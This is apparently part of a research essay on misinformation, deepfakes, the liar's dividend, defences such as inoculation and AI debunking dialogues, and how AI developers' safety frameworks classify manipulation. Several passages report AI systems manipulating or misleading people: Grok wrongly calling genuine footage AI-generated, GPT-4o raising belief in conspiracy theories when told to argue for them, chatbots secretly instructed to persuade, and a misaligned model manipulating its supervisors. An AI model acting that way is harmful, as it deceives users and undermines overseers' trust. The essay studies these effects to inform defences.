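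The two harms are hard to separate in practice. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. PolitiFact reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days. One post, which drew nearly five million views according to Al-Monitor (2026), claimed that genuine footage of him was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was part of his palm, but BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users the footage was AI-generated. Netanyahu then released a clip from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, but the speculation continued. The people who rejected the footage were not especially distrustful in general, since they believed an anonymous post about his fingers.

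### Telling discernment from distrust

Psychologists separate the two harms with signal detection theory, which was first developed for problems such as spotting signals on a radar screen. Suppose each headline feels more or less plausible to a reader. True headlines feel more plausible on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. She calls a headline true if its plausibility passes a certain threshold. Her errors then depend on how far apart the two groups are for her, which is her discernment (d′), and on where she sets the threshold, which is her response bias (c).

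Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, give the standard formulas. H is the share of true headlines that she calls true, and F is the share of false headlines that she calls true:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(40%) is −0.253. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell true from false at all. A positive c means she leans towards answering "false", and a negative c towards "true".

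In an invented example, a group of readers rates 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones as true. Some then take training A and the others take training B.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | d′ | c | Correct answers if 5% of headlines are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 69.5% |
| After training A | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 | 70.3% |
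| After training B | 55% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 56.0% |

Both courses reduce belief in false headlines by 15 percentage points, so they would look equally good on a test with only false headlines. But B has mostly made people distrustful and has barely improved their discernment. On a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines, B's readers would score 65% both before and after the course, and the test's organisers might conclude that the training had done nothing.

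The damage appears when most headlines are true, as they usually are. If 100 of 2,000 headlines are false, B's readers reject 15 more false headlines than before and 285 more true ones. That is 19 true headlines for every false one, so B is worthwhile only if believing a false headline does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. This could be so for emails that ask for a bank password, most of which are also fraudulent, but it is much less likely for flood warnings.

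*News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) notes that when a test simply counts correct answers, someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing can get the same score. Researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation, a popular kind of real-world training, works like A or like B. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments, and their results favour A.

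### What headline tests find and what they miss

Hubeny and colleagues asked 274 American Democrats and Republicans to judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. Participants accepted 28% of the false headlines but only 46% of the true ones, so they rejected more than half of the true headlines. In a second study, 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and accepted 24% of the false ones and 66% of the true ones.

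*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), the largest summary of such tests, pooled 67 articles covering more than 190,000 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations. They also doubted true news more than they believed false news, but this difference was much smaller, at 0.32. Pfänder and Altay suggest that because people see far more true news than false, doubting true news may harm the accuracy of their beliefs more than believing false news does.

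However, this doubt is selective. Participants were too sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.58 standard deviations, but showed no reliable bias about news that suited them. Psychologists call this difference myside bias. A cynical view of institutions also doesn't necessarily make someone a sceptical reader. In both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies, people inclined to believe in secret plots were worse at telling true from false. In the political study, they were also more likely to call headlines true, though this link was not robust.

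The overall tendency towards doubt may partly reflect which headlines researchers choose. They usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to cover claims that have already attracted suspicion. Three of the papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were less discerning than average and tended to believe too much. Pfänder and Altay's main result is therefore good evidence about well-known falsehoods but weak evidence that people are too sceptical of everyday news.

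A wrong answer in these tests also has no consequences, so people might just give the answer that favours their own side. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested this with 1,344 American liberals and conservatives. They wrote 20 short statements based on little-known research findings and reversed half of them. In one experiment, some participants gained $1.50 for each correct judgement and lost $1.50 for each mistake. These participants accepted 38.6% of the true statements that went against their politics, compared with 33.0% among those on a flat fee. Across the three experiments, 66% to 78% of the partisan difference remained when participants had incentives to be accurate. Most of these mistaken answers therefore seem to be sincere. However, people might check a claim if they risked losing a house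 rather than a small bonus.

The link to action is weaker still. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, describes a study in which Americans could tell true from false political information quite well when asked to judge it. When asked what they would share, they were about as likely to choose false items as true ones, even though they chose fewer items overall. Allred and colleagues cite research in which discernment does correlate with behaviour, so the tests are not useless.

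Being asked the question may also make people more careful than they are while scrolling. But Pfänder and Altay point out that people may protect themselves by avoiding outlets they consider unreliable, and a test that shows them the headlines cannot measure this.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read no reply, while others read an invented statement from the politician calling the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Spain's foreign minister had used the first tactic in 2017, when he responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia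 by saying that he had seen fake ones.

When participants had read a text report of the scandal, both statements raised support for the politician, on average by 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one of the statements. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

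When participants had instead watched a video of the politician making the remark, calling it a deepfake made no measurable difference to support in three of four comparisons. The exception was in November 2022, when calling the video of the attack on opponents a deepfake raised support by 0.14. Partisan feeling may have been unusually strong then, just after an election. The excuse may also have become more believable, because 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes by then, up from 78% in February 2021.

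These experiments offer little evidence of general distrust. In the experiment that asked about belief most clearly, 44% of people who saw no reply thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read one or the other statement. Earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, found no reliable change in belief. Trust in the media was never measurably lower after a statement than after silence, so a politician can apparently discredit one story without discrediting the press. However, no more than a third of participants trusted the media to begin with, and a single statement may not be enough to lower that trust further.

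It is also unclear whether the dividend depends on people's fear of fakes. Politicians who responded by claiming misinformation gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised, but only 0.06 more than those who issued a plain denial, a tactic guilty politicians used long before anyone had heard of deepfakes. That smaller difference could have been due to chance.

A later experiment did find that calling a genuine video a deepfake can help the politician shown in it. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested 182 people in Germany, mostly students, for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed each participant a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants who then read a claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out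 of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. Again, trust in the media did not change.

But everyone in this experiment read either a denial or an apology. Apologizing means admitting the allegation, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the deepfake claim raised them. Belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points), which also suggests that the apology caused much of it.

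In at least one real case, the excuse failed almost completely. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not have imitated the inside jokes and overlapping voices in the recording, an argument that is much weaker now that voice cloning has improved. People who comment on a controversial politician's post are a poor sample of the public.

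### How well people recognise synthetic media

The excuse becomes more plausible if people can't tell real recordings from fakes, and they mostly can't. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in 2024 and found that people were right about 56% of the time on average, with 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for voices. The margins of error were wide enough that each of these results could reflect guessing.

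People probably do worse against today's generators than they do in studies, because studies often use old fakes. The clips in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) include two from 2019, a speech announcing that Apollo 11 had failed and an endorsement of Boris Johnson by his opponent Jeremy Corbyn. The cues people learned from early fakes have also stopped working. Current image generators rarely produce extra fingers, so someone who still counts fingers will miss most fakes and sometimes reject a real video, as happened with one of Netanyahu.

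Weak detection does the most harm when fakes are rare. Suppose a viewer calls 55% of fake clips and 45% of genuine ones fake, which gives a d′ of 0.25. If one clip in 20 is fake, 94% of the clips she calls fake are genuine. Fakes are still a small part of what most people see, and *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of them reached only small audiences.

Outside the laboratory, people also judge a recording by who posted it. In March 2024 a news presenter shared a recording in which a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief appeared to plan attacks on civilians. Mohamed found that 82.1% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust of the post. Only about 10% of the reasons given concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter and his motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Most commenters were right to reject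 the post, but they would probably have rejected a genuine recording from the same presenter too.

Warnings about deepfakes can lower belief in genuine material, at least briefly. In two experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warnings did not help people recognise fakes but made them more likely to think that real videos were fake, which is the pattern of training B. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick had found in 2020 that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertain people had less trust in news on social media. Neither result shows that the distrust lasts. Grohmann and colleagues' participants were also doubtful, but the researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes. Even those who had read one politician's apology for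 the genuine clip were, on average, close to "undecided" on whether someone had manipulated it.

Fake videos can damage a person's reputation without causing false belief or general distrust. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment in which fake clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, in *Beyond Credibility*, similarly argue that asking people whether a video is credible does not measure its effect on what they think of the person shown.

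### Findings that would settle the matter

The two views predict different results from a correction. If someone stays at home because of a forged message about the river, exposing the forgery should raise her estimate to 67% again, and she will leave. If she stays because she no longer trusts the official, exposing a forgery won't change her decision, and she needs evidence of how often his warnings have been right. Researchers could randomly assign people who are ignoring sound advice about a storm or a vaccine to receive either a correction of a specific falsehood or the source's record. False belief would be the larger problem in that setting if the correction changed more people's actions, and distrust would be if the record did.

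Researchers would also need to follow the same people for years, testing them on headlines collected automatically from the news. If they accepted fewer true headlines and fewer false ones after a campaign, with d′ unchanged, the campaign would have spread distrust. If they accepted more false headlines and as many true ones as before, it would have spread false belief. Neither change alone would show how much damage the campaign did, because that depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A vaccination study, for instance, could compare illness among people who believed a false rumour with illness among people who ignored accurate advice.

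Research on the liar's dividend still needs an experiment that shows everyone the same genuine video and then compares the effects of silence, a plain denial, a claim that the video is a deepfake, and an apology. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 4,400 people in each group, and Schiff and colleagues had about 1,000. They also want to know whether hearing false deepfake claims repeatedly reduces trust in the media, which none of their experiments could test. If trust stayed level after months of such claims, the dividend Chesney and Citron described would still benefit individual liars, but there would be much less reason to fear that people will stop believing anything.

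## What helps individuals resist

Most of what people read is true, so a defence has to be judged by its effect on belief in true claims as well as false ones. Many studies have measured only belief in false claims.

### Warnings about AI persuasion

The simplest defence against a persuasive chatbot is to tell people beforehand that it may be trying to persuade them. Psychologists have found that people resist more when they recognise a persuader's intent. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

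Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, talked with a model that usually argued against them, and rated their views again. One experiment covered housing policy and the other 15 issues, such as the death penalty and the minimum wage. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could have been due to chance.

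The reduction was about two points on the scale, but the warning may have blocked more than 48% of the actual persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them, and no warning would prevent that part of the measured change.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model was instructed to argue for. This protected them no better than the general warning did.

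Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned people also resist accurate arguments. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells the resident about heavy rain upstream, which without a warning would raise her estimate of the flood risk from 20% to 38%. If a warning halved that change, her estimate would be 29%, just below the 30% at which she would leave, so she would stay. The experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether the protection lasts.

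### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for misleading messages they have not yet seen. The idea dates from the 1960s and borrows from vaccination. People are warned that someone may try to mislead them, then shown a weakened example of the trick with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Older versions prepared people for one claim, while newer ones teach people to recognise general techniques, such as scapegoating, so their designers do not have to predict the next false story.

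Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second inoculation videos using harmless, humorous examples. In the laboratory, participants watched one of the videos or an unrelated one, then judged invented social media posts. Half of the posts used the manipulation technique the inoculation video covered, and the others were similar but did not. The videos improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The gains were smaller for judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and for deciding what to share (0.10 to 0.22).

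The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline that used one of the techniques and had to name the technique. One headline, for example, presented better schools and action on crime as the only two options. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the techniques about 5% more often than a comparison group did. This effect was slightly below the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile. Each view cost about five cents, so each additional correct answer cost a dollar or more.

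Every headline in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had become suspicious of all headlines could have scored better without being any more discerning.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of two popular games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, players spread misinformation on a simulated social network to learn how it works. The reanalysis used a method that separates discernment from response bias. They argued that, where the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false.

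Simchon and colleagues, who include leading proponents of inoculation, replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more distrustful. But another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation made people more distrustful but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment, which suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort.

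The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments behind the favourable result came from one extended research group, so they may share a flaw. For instance, their false items might have unrealistically clear signs of being false.

In the laboratory test of the videos, the trustworthy posts did not use the technique, so anyone who had learned to spot it could sort the posts correctly. Real messages are harder to sort, because an accurate flood warning is frightening and an honest charity appeal may be emotional. A resident who had learned to treat fear as a sign of manipulation might ignore the flood warning. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a trial with a similarly limited benefit. Inoculation helped people with false statements that argued for delaying climate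 action, but not with the other kinds of statement, and the gain was only 0.11 standard deviations.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to prevent this kind of overreaction. Their briefing taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from 214,646 fact-checked claims, and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. They tested it and several alternatives on 749 Americans. Belief in true claims did not fall. The gap between ratings of true and false claims widened by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could have been due to chance. For claims on unfamiliar topics, it widened by 0.42 points, a more reliable result.

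That is encouraging because fact-checkers have not yet reached new claims. But participants rarely seemed to use the briefing consciously. They named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing. An AI model wrote all the false claims, so the result may not apply to falsehoods that people write.

How long inoculation lasts depends on its form. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues compared texts, games and videos in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). One text prepared readers for a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. Its effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of the game *Bad News*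 was 0.78 at first, but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24 and could have been due to chance. The videos could still work after a month.

People who remembered more of the lesson resisted better, and their motivation to resist mattered less. Rereading the text after eight days improved memory three weeks later, so occasional reminders may be more useful than a more alarming first lesson.

### Prompts to consider accuracy

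Accuracy prompts are meant to stop people from sharing falsehoods through inattention. Someone who could recognise a false headline may still share it because she is thinking about whether her friends will enjoy it. A prompt asks her to judge the accuracy of a single headline, in the hope that she will keep accuracy in mind when she decides what to share.

In 2021 Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues reported that Twitter users shared links from more reliable news sources after receiving such a prompt. Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%. If 30% of people would otherwise have shared a headline, about 27% would do so after a prompt.

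An independent replication in 2021 found no effect among its first 701 participants, but a small one after the researchers expanded the sample to 1,583. A prompt's effect is also unlikely to last long, since prompts work by directing attention, and the Twitter study measured sharing only over the following day.

Accuracy prompts have had less effect on what people believe than on what they share. Guo and colleagues found no reliable improvement in discernment from a prompt, and the meta-analysis of 30 experiments found no significant effect either. A prompt gives people no new information about whether a claim is true, so these findings are consistent with the results on sharing. Prompts may still make other lessons more useful. In a trial that Guo and colleagues cite, inoculation against emotional language improved discernment only when people also received an accuracy prompt.

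### Corrections and conversations that debunk

Corrections usually reduce belief in the claim they address. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*) examined the side effects of corrections in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On an imitation Facebook page, participants saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated several true and false claims.

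In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Fact-checks that focused on the person who made the claim also lowered belief in true claims by 0.11 points, while those that focused on the claim itself had no reliable effect on belief in true claims. In Poland, the claim-focused version was the one that reduced belief in true claims, so neither version is clearly less likely to do so.

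On balance, the American fact-checks still improved discernment, which no other intervention did in any of the three countries. A week later, all the American effects had disappeared, including the added doubt about true claims. Stafford cites this study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against inoculation, but it did not test inoculation.

The effects of conversations with AI may last longer because the model can respond to each person's reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

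*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without evidence. Evidence also seems to matter when people do the debunking. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and some attempts seemed to strengthen the belief. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, that "a bad intervention can be worse than no intervention at all." Approaches that checked specific details, such as dates and numbers, tended to work better than general encouragement to be sceptical.

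The same kind of conversation can also spread false beliefs. In early 2026 Costello and colleagues reported on 2,724 Americans who had discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. When the model was told to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and a corrective conversation reversed the new belief.

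In the political experiments, invented claims added little to a model's persuasiveness. The difference may be that a political position usually has plenty of true facts in its favour, while a false conspiracy theory has few. If so, a chatbot's honesty would do much to protect people from conspiracy theories but little to protect them from one-sided political advocacy.

Accepting a correction from an AI does not necessarily teach a person to spot the next falsehood. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images. Talking with an AI raised their accuracy on those items by 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Almost all the decline was in recognising fakes.

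The AI may have made people dependent on it, but boredom or tiredness could also explain the decline, and the study had no comparison group working without AI to rule them out. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI, fell by only 6.8 points, which could have been due to chance. Conditions were also more favourable than in ordinary life, because while preparing the study the researchers had removed the items that the AI judged wrongly.

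People tended to be better at detecting fakes unaided if their AI had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer at the start. This suggests how people might avoid dependence on AI, though these are only correlations from a small study. They do fit the ordinary experience that pupils learn little from copying answers.

### Literacy teaching and reflection

Media literacy teaching is meant to give people habits they can use on any claim, such as checking who published it. The shortest version is a list of tips. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's tips widened the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false news by 26.5% in the United States. Among highly educated people in India the gap widened by 17.5%, but the researchers found no measurable effect in a mostly rural Indian sample.

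Hoes and colleagues had less success. Tips for spotting fake news slightly lowered Americans' belief in false claims without improving their ability to tell true claims from false ones. In both the United States and Poland, tips for spotting political bias lowered belief in true claims but did not measurably lower belief in false ones.

Longer teaching has produced more promising results. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues, reports a trial with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Those who took a four-month course on health misinformation became better at telling true information from false, and the improvement lasted at least four months after the course ended. It also extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. This is much stronger evidence of a lasting skill than a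 test taken minutes after reading a list, but a school course takes far more time and does not reach adults directly.

Another approach asks people to examine their own reasoning. A correction cannot help someone who doesn't read it, and people often avoid information that contradicts their views. According to Allred and colleagues, Tanaka and colleagues found in 2025 that asking people to assess their own tendency to do this improved their discernment, while reading accurate information alone did not. PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* describes a similar method, a short text about five mistakes, including overconfidence and failing to consider alternatives. Researchers tested it in two experiments with a total of 926 people. Neither method requires anyone to decide in advance which claims are false, so they would be harder for a government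 to misuse.

### How the defences compare

The effects in the table use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Target | Effect | Duration | Known cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI persuasion | Opinion change during a chat | Change reduced by 48% | Measured only straight afterwards | May also weaken accurate arguments |
| Inoculation text | One expected claim | 0.74 standard deviations | 0.28 left after 29 days | Defender must predict the claim |
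| Inoculation game | Common manipulation techniques | 0.78 standard deviations, for misleading posts only | No reliable effect after 9 days | Possible doubt about true news; analyses conflict |
| Inoculation video | One manipulation technique | 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations in recognising it | Up to a month | Possible doubt about true news; analyses conflict |
| Accuracy prompt | Careless sharing | About 10% less intention to share false headlines | Followed for a day on Twitter | Little benefit for belief |
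| Fact-check | A specific false claim | About 0.36 points out of 4 in the United States | Gone after a week | Sometimes lowers belief in true claims |
| AI debunking conversation | One conspiracy belief | Belief reduced by about a fifth | At least two months | Same method can promote falsehoods; possible dependence |
| Literacy tips | False news in general | Better discernment in some trials, none in others | Gone after a week in one American trial | Tips about bias lowered belief in true claims |
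| School literacy course | Health misinformation | Better discernment | At least four months | Months of teaching time |
| Reflection on one's reasoning | Avoidance of contrary evidence | Better discernment | Not established | None established |

The resident by the river would need several of these defences. A fact-check could expose the forged message or the looting rumour, and a lesson about personal attacks might make her question the smear against the official. None of them would help if someone had cut the telephone line before the warning arrived.

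### Whose job it is

Critics such as Klenk object that these measures leave people under attack to defend themselves instead of restraining the attackers. Training can also shift the blame onto the victim. If the resident had taken a course and still believed the forgery, her neighbours might say she should have known better, even though the forger wronged her.

Many people will also not put in the effort these defences require. The YouTube campaign showed its videos to about 5.4 million users, and only 18% watched for 30 seconds or more. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 85% of people completed the briefings about persuasion strategies, compared with 92% for the other conditions. Those who do take part may be the people who least need help. Even people who resist every attempt at manipulation lose time checking claims, as the officials did in the Norland scenario.

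Training can help people resist manipulators whom no regulator can control, including foreign intelligence services and sometimes their own government. It also leaves the final judgement to the individual, whereas removing a message requires someone else to decide that she shouldn't see it. These are good reasons to offer people help, but they do not excuse a company or an official who could have stopped the manipulation at its source. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested left about half of the opinion change in place. A chatbot's users cannot delete its secret instructions to persuade them, but whoever runs it can, and doing so would prevent the manipulation altogether.

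## What institutions and laws can do, and who decides what is manipulation

An organisation can protect its decisions without making its staff better at spotting fakes. It can require a second check before sending money, and that rule applies even when the employee handling the payment is tired or completely convinced the request is real. Developers, platforms and governments can act earlier, on the messages themselves, but then somebody has to decide which messages count as manipulation.

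### Organisations that must decide quickly

Early in 2024 fraudsters used a deepfake video call to trick a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, into transferring HK$200 million (about US$25 million). He had first received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected fraud. His doubts disappeared when he joined the call and saw the finance chief and several colleagues he recognised. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, which the Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had built from public recordings of the real people. The worker made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only when he later contacted head office.

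His first suspicion was right, but he tested it through a channel that the fraudsters had set up. The usual remedy is to confirm the request through a second channel, such as by ringing the finance chief on a number from the company's own directory. Employees then don't have to recognise a fake face, which most people can't do reliably. The call is also cheap. Suppose it costs £20 in staff time and would prevent a loss of £20 million. By the rule the resident uses for floods, it is worth making if more than one such request in a million is fraudulent. Police forces and banks widely recommend these calls, but there seems to be no controlled trial of how much fraud they prevent.

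The faces on the screen also looked like several witnesses, although one group of criminals controlled them all. People make the same mistake with written sources. The psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found in 2019 that readers were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on one original source as when each article had its own. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many people count repeated information twice, but that their estimates improved greatly when the experimenters drew attention to the shared origin. An intelligence office could make shared origins visible by noting beside each report where its author got the information, and merging reports with the same origin. The eleven Pravda sites that repeated one claim about drowned Ukrainians would then count as a single source.

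Staff can also write down their own estimates before a discussion. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, and found that seeing other people's answers made the estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues later found that exchanging estimates improved accuracy when everyone had equal influence, but could reduce it when one person dominated. A meeting chaired by a general is closer to having one dominant person, so private estimates should help most there. Neither experiment included an adversary feeding the group false reports.

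Researchers have tested rehearsals more thoroughly, because many companies send their own staff fake versions of phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months, and reported in 2025 that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%. In an earlier study of more than 14,000 employees, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that training people after they failed a test did not make them more resistant and may have made them less so. But when employees could report suspicious emails with one click, their reports exposed new attacks quickly. Rehearsals may therefore be more useful for testing reporting lines and call-back rules than for teaching individuals to notice tricks.

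Every check takes time, and wasting time may be the attacker's aim, as in the Norland scenario. An organisation can limit the delay by deciding in advance which decisions must wait for a check. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the finance worker should check before paying. A flood official with one alarming reading should probably warn people before checking the gauge, because an unnecessary evacuation does less harm than a flood.

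### How AI developers class manipulation

Companies that build AI models publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for before release. In its first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and left it out of the "research categories" that the company studies for possible later tracking.

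OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm could be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

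The company states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not say which it fails. Novelty is an unlikely reason, since no campaigner in 2021 could have held a million separate conversations, each as persuasive as a champion debater's, for the price of some computing time. Severity and speed are more plausible reasons. A manipulated election could do great harm, but it would directly cause few deaths, and voters might undo the result at the next election. Measurement is also a problem, because an experiment can show how far a model moves opinions but not whether this would lead to a disaster.

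OpenAI instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as the one that exposed the Russian research centre in Latin America. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Fortune also cited an unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

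Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it there. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The slowness of the harm may also be one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out altogether.

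King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that these tests are based on the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Google has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents next. Such large experiments take time, however, while developers release new models every few months. Counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for these experiments.

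Anthropic's position lies between the other two. The threshold table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation of the public. The policy treats manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do to the people who supervise it. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet a California law and other regulations, does include harmful manipulation.

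OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets risk levels for those three but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often handle better by monitoring after release.

| Company | Its own safety framework | Its framework for regulators |
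|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persuasion removed in April 2025 | Manipulation listed, with no risk levels |
| Google DeepMind | One exploratory threshold for manipulation | Not compared here |
| Anthropic | No threshold for manipulating the public | Manipulation assessed |

OpenAI and Anthropic list manipulation as a separate risk only in the documents they write for regulators. This suggests that the European Code of Practice, which names harmful manipulation, has had some effect on what companies write. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but this gave it no reason to reconsider persuasion.

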